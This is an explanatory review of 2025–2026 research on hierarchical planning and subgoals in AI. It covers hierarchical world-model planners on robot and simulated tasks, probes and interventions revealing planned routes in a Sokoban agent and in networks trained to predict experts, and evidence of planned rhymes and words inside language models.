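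In tests on recordings of robot arms, an ordinary world model needed up to 16 predictions in a row to predict two seconds ahead, while a long-range model, trained on longer stretches, needed one. The ordinary model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the long-range model was more accurate from about one and a half seconds.

Planning also fails when the agent must first move away from the goal. If the goal picture shows a cup on a platform with the arm beside it, the arm can match its position in the picture by going straight to the platform. But to move the cup, it has to go down to it first, which temporarily makes the match worse. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead will usually take the direct route and leave the cup behind.

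### Two predictors in one latent space

The researchers' system, HWM, adds a second predictor for longer timescales. Both predictors use the same latent states, so a state that the longer-range one predicts can serve directly as a goal for the shorter-range one.

The upper predictor takes macro-actions as input instead of single movements. Another network produces each macro-action by compressing a sequence of movements into a short code, which was four numbers long in the robot experiments. For training, the researchers cut the robot recordings into segments of up to four seconds and picked a random moment within each. The upper predictor learned to predict the state at that moment, and then the state at the end of the segment, from the macro-actions in between.

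When HWM plans, its upper level looks for the macro-actions m₁ to m_H that minimise

‖F₂(m₁, …, m_H; z₁) − g‖

and its lower level looks for the movements that minimise

‖F₁(a₁, …, aₕ; z₁) − s₁‖, where s₁ = F₂(m₁; z₁)

F₂ is the upper predictor and F₁ is the lower one. The subgoal, s₁, is the state that F₂ predicts will follow the first macro-action. In the cup task, the upper level planned two macro-actions at a time and compared only the final state with the goal picture, so the first macro-action could move the arm away from the goal, for example down to the cup, without penalty.

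The researchers compared HWM with planners that used only the lower world model, on a real Franka robot arm and in two simulated tasks. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, and in the maze task, it finds its way through layouts that were not in its training data.

| Task | One level | Two levels | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm, pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 70% | 50 per planner |
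| Franka arm, the same with a box | 0% | 60% | 50 per planner |
| Franka arm, open or close a drawer | 29% | 71% | 35 per planner |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% | Not stated |
| Mazes, longest routes | 44% | 83% | Not stated |

The 50 cup trials repeated ten arrangements five times each, and repetitions of the same arrangement usually had the same outcome. HWM succeeded every time in six arrangements and never in two. The trials are therefore closer to ten independent attempts than to 50, although 35 successes to none is still convincing.

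The maze result is less certain because the paper reports a different figure in a separate comparison of model sizes. There, the one-level planner scores 63 per cent on the longest routes, not 44, which would cut the advantage of two levels from 39 percentage points to 20. The same comparison suggests that model size does not explain the advantage, since a one-level model with slightly more parameters than the whole of HWM scored only 15 per cent on Push-T.

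In the most informative test, the researchers gave the one-level planner a subgoal. It had to reach a picture of the arm at the point of grasping the cup or box before it tried to reach the final picture. Its success rate rose from zero to 80 per cent with both objects. The world model could evidently already predict the necessary movements, and the planner had failed because it had no subgoal. HWM found subgoals by itself that were nearly as good.

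The upper level's subgoals depended on the length of the macro-action code. When the code had fewer than four numbers, the upper level often failed to produce a workable plan. When it had many more, the upper level proposed subgoals that the lower level could not reach, because reaching them required a detour. The researchers settled on four numbers for the robot arm, so the subgoals were the right size partly because people adjusted the code.

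A robot can pick up a cup without a planner of this kind. π₀.₅-DROID, a robot policy that outputs short sequences of movements directly, placed the cup in 68 per cent of trials and the box in 36 per cent. It received its goal in words and had learned from far more data, so its results are only loosely comparable with the planner's.

### A separate latent space for each level

HWM's levels share one latent space, so its upper level has to predict details that may not matter over long timescales. A later system from several of the same researchers, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), trained up to four levels together and gave each its own latent space, which is close to what LeCun had proposed.

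The lowest level encodes camera images. Each higher level encodes the latent states of the level below and takes steps that are twice as long. A step at the four levels covers 5, 10, 20 and 40 movements. Every level has the same kind of training objective:

L = (1/c) Σ ‖F(earlier states, actions) − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the average error over c predictions, where F is the level's prediction and z is the latent state that actually followed. The encoder could minimise this term alone by giving every image the same latent state, which would make the next state trivial to predict. The second term prevents this by penalising a level if its latent states, collected in Z, do not follow a bell curve in every direction. λ sets the size of the penalty.

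Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor to reduce the prediction error. A level can therefore lower its error by predicting better or by no longer encoding what it cannot predict. For example, an ant robot's place in a maze is easier to predict 40 movements ahead than the position of its legs, which is hard to predict that far ahead.

Planning starts at the top. The highest level chooses macro-actions that minimise

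‖ẑ_H − g‖²

where ẑ_H is the last state in its plan and g is its own encoding of the goal picture. Each lower level then minimises

‖E(ŷ₂) − ẑ₁‖²

Here ẑ₁ is the first state in the upper level's plan, and ŷ₂ is the state the lower level predicts after two of its own steps. The upper level's encoder E maps ŷ₂ into the upper level's representation so that the two can be compared. The lower level only has to match what the upper level represents, so if the upper level encodes the ant's location but not its legs, the legs can be in any position.

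Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 50 tasks per environment and repeated the training three times. The environments were a maze for a simulated ant, a set of four rooms, a robot arm that lifts a cube, and Push-T. The table shows average success.

| Environment | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
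| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

Three levels did best in the first three environments. The drop from three levels to four in the ant maze is uncertain because the four-level result varied a lot between training runs, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. When another group retrained the models with the official settings, success in the ant maze was 45, 59 and 62 per cent with two, three and four levels, so adding a fourth level didn't lower it.

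Zhang and colleagues also separated the benefit of planning in stages from that of a more abstract description. When all levels shared one latent space, as in HWM, the planner succeeded only about half as often as three-level H-JEPA in the ant maze, but just as often in the four rooms. They then had the lowest level plan alone but measure its distance from the goal in an upper level's latent space. With the three-level ant model, this succeeded at most 22 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the full planner. A better distance measure by itself therefore explains little of that model's gain. It explains more in the four rooms, where the lowest level alone succeeded 71 per cent of the time when it measured distance at the third level.

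### What the upper levels keep

Zhang and colleagues tested what each level represents using probes, small networks trained to recover a given fact from the latent state. In the ant maze, the probes could recover the ant's location at every level, but they recovered the state of its body less and less accurately at higher levels. The four rooms contained a distracting dot that moved smoothly and occasionally jumped to a random place. The probes also recovered the dot's position less accurately at higher levels, but they could still recover the agent's position.

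This did not happen in every set of recordings. The researchers compared how quickly the fastest and slowest parts of each scene changed. In the ant maze, the four rooms and recordings of a simulated humanoid, the fastest part changed 3.1 to 12.7 times as quickly as the slowest, and the second level dropped much of the fast information. In Push-T, the cube task and DROID, a collection of real robot videos, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and the second level kept almost everything. The gap between the two groups' ratios is clear, but six sets of recordings are too few to establish a general rule.

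By the duration test, this is an advance on a manager that acts every eight steps. The designers still fix how far ahead each level predicts, but each level can learn which facts remain useful over that time. A slowly changing fact, such as the ant's location, still becomes a goal only when the planner picks a location to reach.

The slowest-changing information is not always the most useful, either. In the DROID videos, the room, the lighting and the objects differ between recordings but stay the same within each one. A model trained only to predict can therefore do very well by encoding the room and ignoring the arm. This happened when Zhang and colleagues trained on DROID with the objective above, and the resulting plans were useless.

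The researchers fixed this by adding a third term, which requires the model to infer the robot's action from two successive latent states, so the encoder must keep track of the arm. With this term, two levels produced plans closer to those of the human operators than one level did. They compared paths on 16 recorded clips and did not run the plans on a robot, so the result gives little indication of how often the robot would complete the task.

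### Why more levels failed on Push-T

Push-T is the clearest failure, and there are two explanations for it. The first, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the recordings are too short. A training sample for a four-level model has to cover 121 consecutive movements, and the Push-T recordings average only 125. The three-level model could use 58 per cent as many samples as the one-level model, and the four-level model only 14 per cent.

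Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, think that the top level's steps are too long. In 40 movements the agent can touch the block, push it and lose contact again, and a model that sees only the first and last moments may not be able to tell what happened in between. When they used a better planner with the same world models, success with four levels remained at about 1 per cent, which suggests that the problem is in the world model, not the search. This result doesn't show which explanation is right, but longer recordings with the same step length would help to distinguish between them.

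A designer has to choose the number of levels to suit the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the upper levels learn from segments of varying length instead of fixed steps, but did not try it.

### Whose goals were in the recordings

None of these models received subgoal labels, but their training data came largely from agents that already had purposes. People operated the robots in DROID, and a trained walking controller moved the ant. In one set of ant recordings, called "explore", the ant picked a new random direction every ten steps. In the other, called "stitch", it followed the shortest path to a goal four cells away.

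Zhang and colleagues trained one-level and two-level models on these recordings and compared them in the ant maze. With only the explore recordings, the one-level model succeeded in 18 per cent of tasks and the two-level model in 11 per cent. Adding a second level raised success from 11 to 21 per cent with only the stitch recordings, and from 19 to 54 per cent with both kinds. The best result, 67 per cent, came from training the lower level on the explore recordings and the upper level on the goal-directed stitch recordings. Swapping the two kinds of recordings reduced success to 2 per cent.

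The upper level helped only when its training data included journeys by an ant that was already heading somewhere. The researchers attribute this to the incoherence of the random walks, which have little long-term pattern to learn. If so, long reward-free walks with fewer changes of direction might also work. They did not test such walks, so it remains unclear whether an upper level can learn as much from aimless experience.

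### Subgoals without a goal picture

Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, rely on purposeful recordings more openly. They wanted a planner that needs no goal picture, since a robot's users often don't have one. Their upper level is a network G that looks at the current latent state and predicts the state 25 steps later:

ẑ₂₅ = G(z₀)

One version of G also takes earlier states as input, and another predicts several subgoals at once and uses the first. The agent then uses the ordinary world model to search for movements that reach the predicted state. After 25 steps, G predicts the next subgoal.

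Masip and colleagues trained G on successful Push-T demonstrations and ran 256 test episodes in each condition. When the block was 75 steps from its target, the better version succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the one-level planner, which did receive a goal picture. From random starting positions, the success rates were 82 per cent and zero. With only 200 carefully chosen demonstrations, the success rate from random starts was still 76 per cent.

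The one-level result here is far below the 40 per cent that Zhang and colleagues obtained with the same type of world model at the same distance. The two groups used different search methods and test rules, so the failure of one-level planning depends partly on how well the planner is set up.

FF-JEPA's subgoals are predictions of what a successful demonstrator would do next, not steps chosen to reach a goal that it represents. They lead to the target because every demonstration it learned from ended with the block there. If someone wanted the block elsewhere, the subgoal predictor G would still predict states that lead to the old position. Masip and colleagues also saw episodes in which the predicted subgoal looked right but the agent drifted away from it, and others in which G predicted a state without any agent in it.

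### The cost of planning and the trouble with good plans

Searching at every level is slow. Li and colleagues measured H-JEPA's planner and found that the search took about 97 per cent of the running time on the longer tasks. One ant-maze episode with four levels took 92.5 seconds on a powerful graphics processor.

WARP-JEPA replaces most of the search with networks that propose plans directly. At the top level, a network generates 32 plans, and the world model predicts where each one leads. The planner picks the plan that ends closest to the goal, and the levels below do the same with 16 proposals each. The proposal networks learned partly from the world model's predictions and partly by imitating recorded actions. Across 30 world models, episodes on the longer tasks ran between 9.6 and 18.8 times faster. Success rates often improved too, for example from 45 to 79 per cent in the ant maze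 with two levels.

Surprisingly, a quicker and less thorough search did better, partly because a thorough search can exploit mistakes in the world model. On Push-T, Li and colleagues compared how close to the goal the model predicted different plans would end, with lower scores meaning closer.

| Source of the plan | Predicted distance from the goal | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded expert actions | 215 | Not tested |
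| Original search | 17 | 42% |
| Best of 32 proposals | 74 | 48% |

The model predicted that the original search's plans would end about 13 times closer to the goal than the expert's actions. The search was much more likely to have found actions whose results the model predicts wrongly. The difference in success across the 150 test tasks could be due to chance, but the shorter predicted distance clearly brought no advantage.

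A hierarchy makes this problem more serious. If the upper level's plan relies on an error in the world model, its first predicted state may be one that the agent can never reach, and every level below will then work towards that state. For example, a delivery robot could keep trying to reach a doorway that exists only in its model of the building.

### Where the top-level goal is kept

The networks in HWM and H-JEPA learn what their latent states and macro-actions represent, and they learn to predict the result of each macro-action. The agent finds subgoals by searching through these predictions rather than taking them from a predefined list. The designers choose the number of levels, the time between predictions and how often the agent replans. They also supply a goal image for every task, whereas LeCun envisaged intrinsic objectives.

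These systems do best on the subordination test. The planner selects a subgoal only because the upper level predicts that it leads towards the goal, and drops it at the next round of planning if another looks better. In the four-room experiments, each door had a 50 per cent chance of being closed at the start of an episode, so the agent could not rely on one fixed route. Three-level H-JEPA reached its goal 96 per cent of the time. But the training recordings also contained closed doors, and no door closed during an attempt. A harder test would shut a door after the agent had set off towards it.

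In HWM and H-JEPA, the top-level goal persists because an ordinary program, written by the researchers, stores the goal picture and compares every new plan with it. The predictors never receive this goal. If someone replaced the picture, the next plan would serve the new goal, and if someone deleted it, nothing in the networks would direct plans toward the old one. In Director, by comparison, a trained network picks the goals.

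The medium-term goals do not persist inside the networks either. H-JEPA's planner starts from scratch after every ten movements. With three levels, the top level sets a subgoal 20 movements ahead, but the planner discards it halfway there and computes another. The new subgoal will often be similar, because the goal picture hasn't changed and the agent has moved only a little.

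## Subgoals found inside networks trained to act

Unlike H-JEPA, many agents have no separate planner that computes subgoals. A single network turns observations into actions, so any subgoals they have formed must be in its internal activity. Two studies from 2025 looked for subgoals there. One examined an agent that had learned to solve a puzzle from reward, and the other networks that had learned to predict the actions of expert agents without any information about the experts' goals.

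### Probes and interventions

Suppose investigators suspect that the delivery robot's network represents which door the robot is heading for. They record the network's activity during many deliveries and note which door the robot eventually used. They then train a probe to predict the door from activity recorded several seconds earlier. A linear probe, the most common kind, has a list of weights wₖ for each door k and computes the score

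wₖ · h

where h is the list of numbers that describes the activity. It picks the door with the highest score.

Researchers keep probes simple because a large classifier might compute the answer itself. If h contains the robot's position and a map of the building, a powerful probe could predict the door from those even if the robot had not chosen one. One check is to train a second probe on the robot's raw observations. If it does just as well, the first probe's accuracy is little evidence of what the network computes.

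A successful probe shows that the network's activity contains information, but not that the network uses it. The activity may also reveal whether the lights are on, even if that makes no difference to what the robot does. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activity and watch the robot's behaviour. They might add the probe's weights for the side door to h, which raises the probe's score for that door, and see whether the robot goes there.

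Any large disturbance to a network's activity is likely to change what a robot does, so a change in behaviour isn't enough to show that the network uses the altered information. The robot has to do what that information would lead it to do, and more often than after a random change of the same size. With enough freedom to adjust the activity, investigators could also make a network do things it would never do by itself. A probe reduces this risk because it determines what to change before anyone has seen the effect on behaviour.

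### Planning without a world model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to an agent that plays Sokoban. The player moves around an eight-by-eight grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

The agent used a design from Guez and colleagues (2019) and was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no world model. It was a recurrent network whose memory had the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. It updated this memory three times before every move and learned from reward over 250 million moves. Guez and colleagues had noticed that such agents behave as though they plan, but a large stock of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

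Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would track two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after watching the whole episode.

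The researchers trained probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They used a score that gives all five answers equal weight, because nothing happens on many of the squares and a probe could otherwise look accurate by always predicting "never". Each square's probe received only that square's 32 numbers from one layer, but it predicted both facts far better than a probe trained on the raw observation. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly improved its predictions. The agent apparently stores its expectations about a square in the part of its memory that corresponds to that square.

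Across the whole board, the probes' predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with a step missing. As these routes developed at the start of levels, some grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at once. In one example, the agent formed a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was not feasible. In another, it switched a box to a different target.

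Other examples show the agent planning in levels unlike those it trained on, including some in which walls appear or disappear. These examples are similar to the locked-door test, but they don't measure how often the agent succeeds.

The researchers also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra memory updates. Over these updates, the probes became more accurate at predicting what the agent later did. We would expect this if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

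### Steering the Sokoban agent

To find out whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route to the same end. By default the agent takes the short one. In 200 levels the choice concerned the agent's own path, and in another 200 it concerned the path of a box. (Each set contained 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions.) The researchers changed the memory of a square by

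g′ = g + wₖ

where g is the square's 32 numbers in one layer and wₖ is the probe's weights for answer k. At every step they added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the weights for a direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had moved onto that square or pushed the box off it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

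| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe's weights | Agent's path, random weights | Box's path, probe's weights | Box's path, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route can divert the agent from it. Their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points for the agent's own path. The probe's weights worked better at every layer and gave much more consistent results. The evidence is weakest for boxes in layer 1.

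The box levels are more informative than the others. To push a box to the right, the agent first has to get to the left of it. The researchers altered only the agent's memory of where the box would go, marking a direction only at the box's starting square. The agent then had to find the steps to the correct side of the box and the rest of the long route. It chose its movements to bring about a condition it represented, as the definition of a goal requires.

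The plans and the benefit of extra thinking time also appeared together during training. The researchers saved a copy of the agent after every million moves, up to 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well the probes worked and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved if it first stood still for five steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. This is weak evidence alone, because many abilities improve during training, but it fits the results of the interventions.

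Within one episode, the agent passes the subordination test, because its steps serve the boxes' routes and it drops a route that will not work. It also modestly passes the duration test, since a box's route may take many moves and no designer set the number. It does well on origin because it learned these routes from reward, without being given subgoals or examples of anyone else's play. Bush and colleagues chose the two facts to look for, but their choice did not influence what the agent learned.

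The interventions do not show whether a new plan would last by itself, because the researchers renewed the "never" signal at every step. They also did not look for a representation of the final goal, which is to have all four boxes on targets. That goal is the same in every level, so the agent could act on it without representing it.

The network's memory is laid out like the board, which may make such plans unusually easy to form and to detect. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, and in the original kind playing a small version of *Pac-Man*. They leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

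### Networks that predict experts

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (December 2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google asked what a network can learn about goals by predicting what other agents do. Learning by prediction is closer to how language models learn from text.

In their tasks, an agent has to visit coloured squares in a set order, and the episode ends if it enters a coloured square out of turn. One version uses a seven-by-seven grid with eight colours and four subgoals, each a pair of colours visited one after the other. In the other version, a simulated ant controls its eight joints to walk between four colours, each of which is a subgoal. The positions of the colours and walls change every episode.

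The training recordings came from experts, each pursuing a sequence of three subgoals. In the grid world, the expert was a program that calculates shortest paths. For the ant, it was an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a hint in every square about which way to go. The recordings contain the experts' observations and actions, but no rewards or description of the task.

The later test used longer sequences, with six subgoals in the grid world and four for the ant. According to the task lists, every transition in these sequences was new. For example, the ant had to visit colours 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order, but none of the tasks in the recordings required going straight from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3.

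Pretraining minimised

L = Σ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ) − λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ) ]

where the sum runs over all time steps, aₜ is the expert's action at time t and oₜ is what it observed. The first term is small if the network gave a high probability to the expert's next action. The second does the same for the next observation, with a weight of λ. The objective only ever asks for a prediction one step ahead, but a network will predict an expert's next step better if it can work out where the expert is going.

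Linear probes suggested that the networks inferred the expert's current subgoal. In a six-layer network trained on the grid world, the probes' accuracy at identifying the subgoal rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle layers. Guessing among four subgoals would give about 25 per cent. High accuracy is difficult because a probe has to answer at every step, and an expert's first steps toward red may be the same as its first steps toward green. The probes gave more probability to the correct subgoal as the expert went on.

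The researchers then tested whether they could make a network pursue a chosen subgoal. They changed the activity between two layers by

eₜ ← eₜ + U eₜ

where eₜ is the activity at time t, as a list of numbers, and U is a matrix that determines how much of each number to add to the others. They trained one matrix for each subgoal, using the true labels and keeping the network fixed. When they let the network act and switched between the matrices in the right order, it had a high success rate on the new, longer sequences.

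The matrices worked best in the middle layers of the network, although the probes could decode the subgoal from layers almost up to the output. By the last layers, the network has probably converted the destination into a movement, so changing the destination there is too late to affect that movement.

This test is looser than the one in Sokoban, because the researchers trained the matrices to produce the behaviour they were looking for. The ant's matrices each contained 65,536 adjustable numbers, so some of the skill could have come from the matrices themselves. But the matrices also worked in orders absent from their training, which would be surprising if they had only memorised movements.

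### The metacontroller

The matrices still required someone to label the subgoals. To avoid the need for labels, Kobayashi and colleagues froze the pretrained network and added a second network, the metacontroller, which learns what matrices to produce and when to change them.

At each step, an encoder proposes a code z̃ₜ, a list of eight numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean μₜ and variance Σₜ. A switching unit outputs a number βₜ between 0 and 1. The code in force is then

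zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

The old code stays the same if βₜ is 0, and the proposal replaces it if βₜ is 1. A decoder turns zₜ into a matrix Uₜ, which changes the frozen network's activity as before.

During training, the encoder receives the whole recording, because the later part shows where the expert was going. The switching unit doesn't use later parts of the recording, so it can still work when the agent acts for itself and has no recording.

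The metacontroller learns by minimising

L = Σ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ) + α D( N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term rewards codes that help to predict the expert's actions. The second, with weight α, penalises the encoder when the bell curve for its proposals, N(μₜ, Σₜ), differs from a standard one, N(0, I), that carries no information about the recording.

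The loss penalizes frequent switching only indirectly. When βₜ is 0, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can use the standard bell curve, which adds no divergence to the loss. Suppose specifying a destination adds 2 units of divergence, and an expert visits three destinations in 60 steps. A metacontroller that specified the destination at every step would add 120 units, while one that specified it only when it changed would add 6.

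After training, βₜ was close to 0 most of the time and close to 1 when the expert changed subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues call the match essentially perfect and illustrate it with three recordings from each environment. The metacontroller never received the number of subgoals or their durations.

The researchers also collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour, then inserted them partway through runs in other layouts. This raised the share of runs that reached the chosen colour from 23 to 36 per cent. Inserting a code for colour 1 just after the ant had reached colour 0, a transition that its training tasks did not include, raised success from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes carry information about destinations, but most runs still failed to reach the chosen colour. Some of these failures may have occurred because the researchers had collected the codes from random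 runs.

### Why the first network has to stay frozen

The subgoals disappeared when Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together with the same loss. For most values of α, the metacontroller switched once, at the beginning, and kept a single code for the whole episode. In the ant experiment, this happened even though the first network had been pretrained. It resembles the collapse of option-critic agents that use one option for an entire task.

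They examined the difference by varying α and comparing how much information the codes carried with how well the metacontroller predicted actions. With a frozen network, slightly more information made the predictions much better at one point, where the switches also lined up with the subgoals. Training therefore arrived at this solution for a wide range of α. This sharp improvement did not appear when both networks were learning.

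The researchers conclude that pretraining builds a representation that already matches the subgoals. The collapse may occur because a network still learning can adapt to a code that describes the whole route at once. A frozen network may respond only to the kind of information it already represents, which is one destination at a time.

The pretrained network formed usable representations of subgoals even when the experts took some random steps. However, the metacontroller compressed these representations into codes less well when its own training recordings were noisy, so the researchers gave it especially clean demonstrations.

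### Reinforcement learning over the codes

So far the metacontroller has only helped to imitate experts. To solve a new task, Kobayashi and colleagues use a method they call internal reinforcement learning. They replace the encoder with a policy that picks a code from the network's past activity, and keep everything else fixed. Each code stays active until βₜ passes a threshold, and then the policy picks the next one. The agent earns a reward of 1 for visiting all the colours in the right order and 0 otherwise.

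Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the pretrained network's single-step actions. When the network acted by random sampling, it completed the test sequence only about once in a million attempts. The learning rule gives each episode the weight

A = (R − R̄) / (σ + δ)

where R is its reward, R̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the batch, and δ is a small constant. If every episode in a batch fails, A is zero throughout and the network learns nothing. With batches of a thousand episodes, only about one batch in a thousand would contain a success.

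Codes make the search much smaller. If each code led reliably to one of the grid world's four subgoals, six codes chosen at random would all be correct once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts on average.

Internal reinforcement learning achieved a high success rate in both environments, though the ant's rate is relative to that of the expert, which completed only about 70 per cent of the test tasks. The four methods compared with it all failed to learn the task within a million episodes: ordinary reinforcement learning on single-step actions, an earlier hierarchical method called CompILE, internal reinforcement learning with two networks that had trained together, and a version that picked a new code at every step.

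The version that chose a new code at every step started with a high success rate but could not improve. Its main problem was evidently credit assignment rather than exploration, because it made a choice at every step, while the full method made only a few per episode. In Nachum and colleagues' experiments with HIRO, better exploration explained most of the advantage of hierarchy. Here, keeping a choice for longer also helped the agent learn from its successes.

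The researchers searched for good settings for every method and ran each one 30 times, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for the failures. But they had to adapt CompILE to their own setup, so its result is weaker evidence about the original CompILE.

### Whose subgoals they were

This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn how long its subgoals should last. Director and the world-model planners used intervals that their designers had fixed. CompILE requires a maximum number of segments and an expected rate of switching, neither of which the metacontroller requires.

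But it needs a suitable value of α. The researchers tried seven values and kept the settings that gave the best results in the later reinforcement learning. Reward on the final task therefore slightly influenced how the recordings were divided, even though the metacontroller never received any reward.

The more important limitation is that the subgoals came from experts that were already pursuing them, in tasks that the researchers had built out of those same subgoals. The networks therefore recovered a division that already existed. The Sokoban agent had no expert to copy, so its routes are better evidence that an agent can form its own subgoals.

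The system also has two levels because its designers added one network to another, and they supply the final goal through the reward. The policy chooses codes for what they contribute to that reward, so the codes are in one sense subordinate to the final goal. But the policy cannot replace a code until the switching unit triggers a change, and that unit learned from experts that rarely turned back from one colour to seek another. The researchers did not test what happens if a subgoal becomes useless before the agent reaches it.

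There is some evidence of persistence. The agent's observations don't show which colours it has already visited, and the grid-world test includes two of the subgoals twice, so the agent has to remember its place in the sequence. But a wrong colour ends the episode, so these experiments don't test whether the agent would return to its task after a mistake.

### Larger networks in 2026

Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about the size of their method's advantage because the experiments were so controlled. They used small networks, with layers 256 numbers wide, and suggest testing the method on larger models and on reasoning by language models.

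There appears to be no published replication yet, and no test of the metacontroller on a large language model. By early 2026, an independent reimplementation, listed on ecosyste.ms as *metacontroller*, had an initial version working on a different grid world, and work on the coloured-square task was continuing. Its description gives no success rates, so it cannot yet confirm the original results.

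Some related methods do use language models. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* describes one that uses reinforcement learning to look for hidden structure that stays consistent over time, then trains the model on the resulting data. Across two sets of programming problems, the trained models scored on average 8 points higher than the original models and 4 points higher than a baseline trained by next-token prediction. These results are encouraging for the general approach, but they do not show that the structures work as subgoals. In *HiPER* (2026), a language-model agent keeps or replaces its current subgoal at each turn, much as the switching unit does, but the designers built in the separation between planning and execution.

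*Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) gives a reason to expect switching to be useful in language models. Researchers often steer these models by adding the same vector to their activations at every step. The paper argues that this is poorly suited to multi-step reasoning, because different phases need different changes.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) tested how the strategies that reinforcement learning produces depend on a model's pretraining data. It varied how often a certain kind of simplifying step occurred in the data and whether such steps came in sustained runs. A control had the same proportion of simplifying steps but fewer in a row. Sustained runs influenced the strategies that emerged later more than the number of simplifying steps did.

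The paper also found that reinforcement learning compressed familiar sequences of small steps into larger units, rather than simply strengthening a complete strategy the model already had. If subgoals form the same way, an agent may need data containing long, purposeful procedures, but it can still build new units from them.

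## Planning found inside language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in pretraining it is trained only to predict the next one. Kobayashi and colleagues' small networks learned from recordings in much the same way, yet they came to represent where an expert was heading. A large language model might similarly represent where its text is heading. Since 2025, researchers have looked for such internal plans and tried to find out how far ahead they reach.

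### A rhyme chosen before the line

Rhyming couplets are a good place to look for planning, because the last word of the second line has to both rhyme and make sense. A writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the end of that line may find that no word does both.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model's activity using a second network, trained to re-express that activity as features that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

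When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model moved towards "habit" and changed the words before the rhyme to suit it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had also helped to produce the word "like", by promoting features for comparisons. The researchers also took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at the line break after "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model had originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the added feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70 per cent of cases.

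These changes worked only at the line break, and the planning features were not active on later words. A language model can use its activity from earlier tokens, so it can store the planned word once and reuse it while writing the line.

This fits the definition of a goal used here, because the model represents a condition (a line that ends in "rabbit") and chooses words that lead to it. The choice of "like" is also a simple case of subordination. Some lines led up to their new endings less well. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which looks more like an ordinary line with the wrong last word.

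It is unclear how often the model plans like this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or their method may have missed the features. They report that the method gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they describe in detail are successes.

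### A stricter definition of planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the poem result to define planning and tested the definition on models that anyone can download. Under this definition, a model's representation of a future word or concept must cause the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

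In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a language model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This is not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway. Using a probe to predict later text from the model's internal state gives even weaker evidence of planning. A probe could easily predict future numbers from a model that is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model is not planning.

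Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant" next. They collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 should be followed by "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time. They tested five sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". The middle two got some of the "an" cases right, and only the largest got more than 80 per cent of them.

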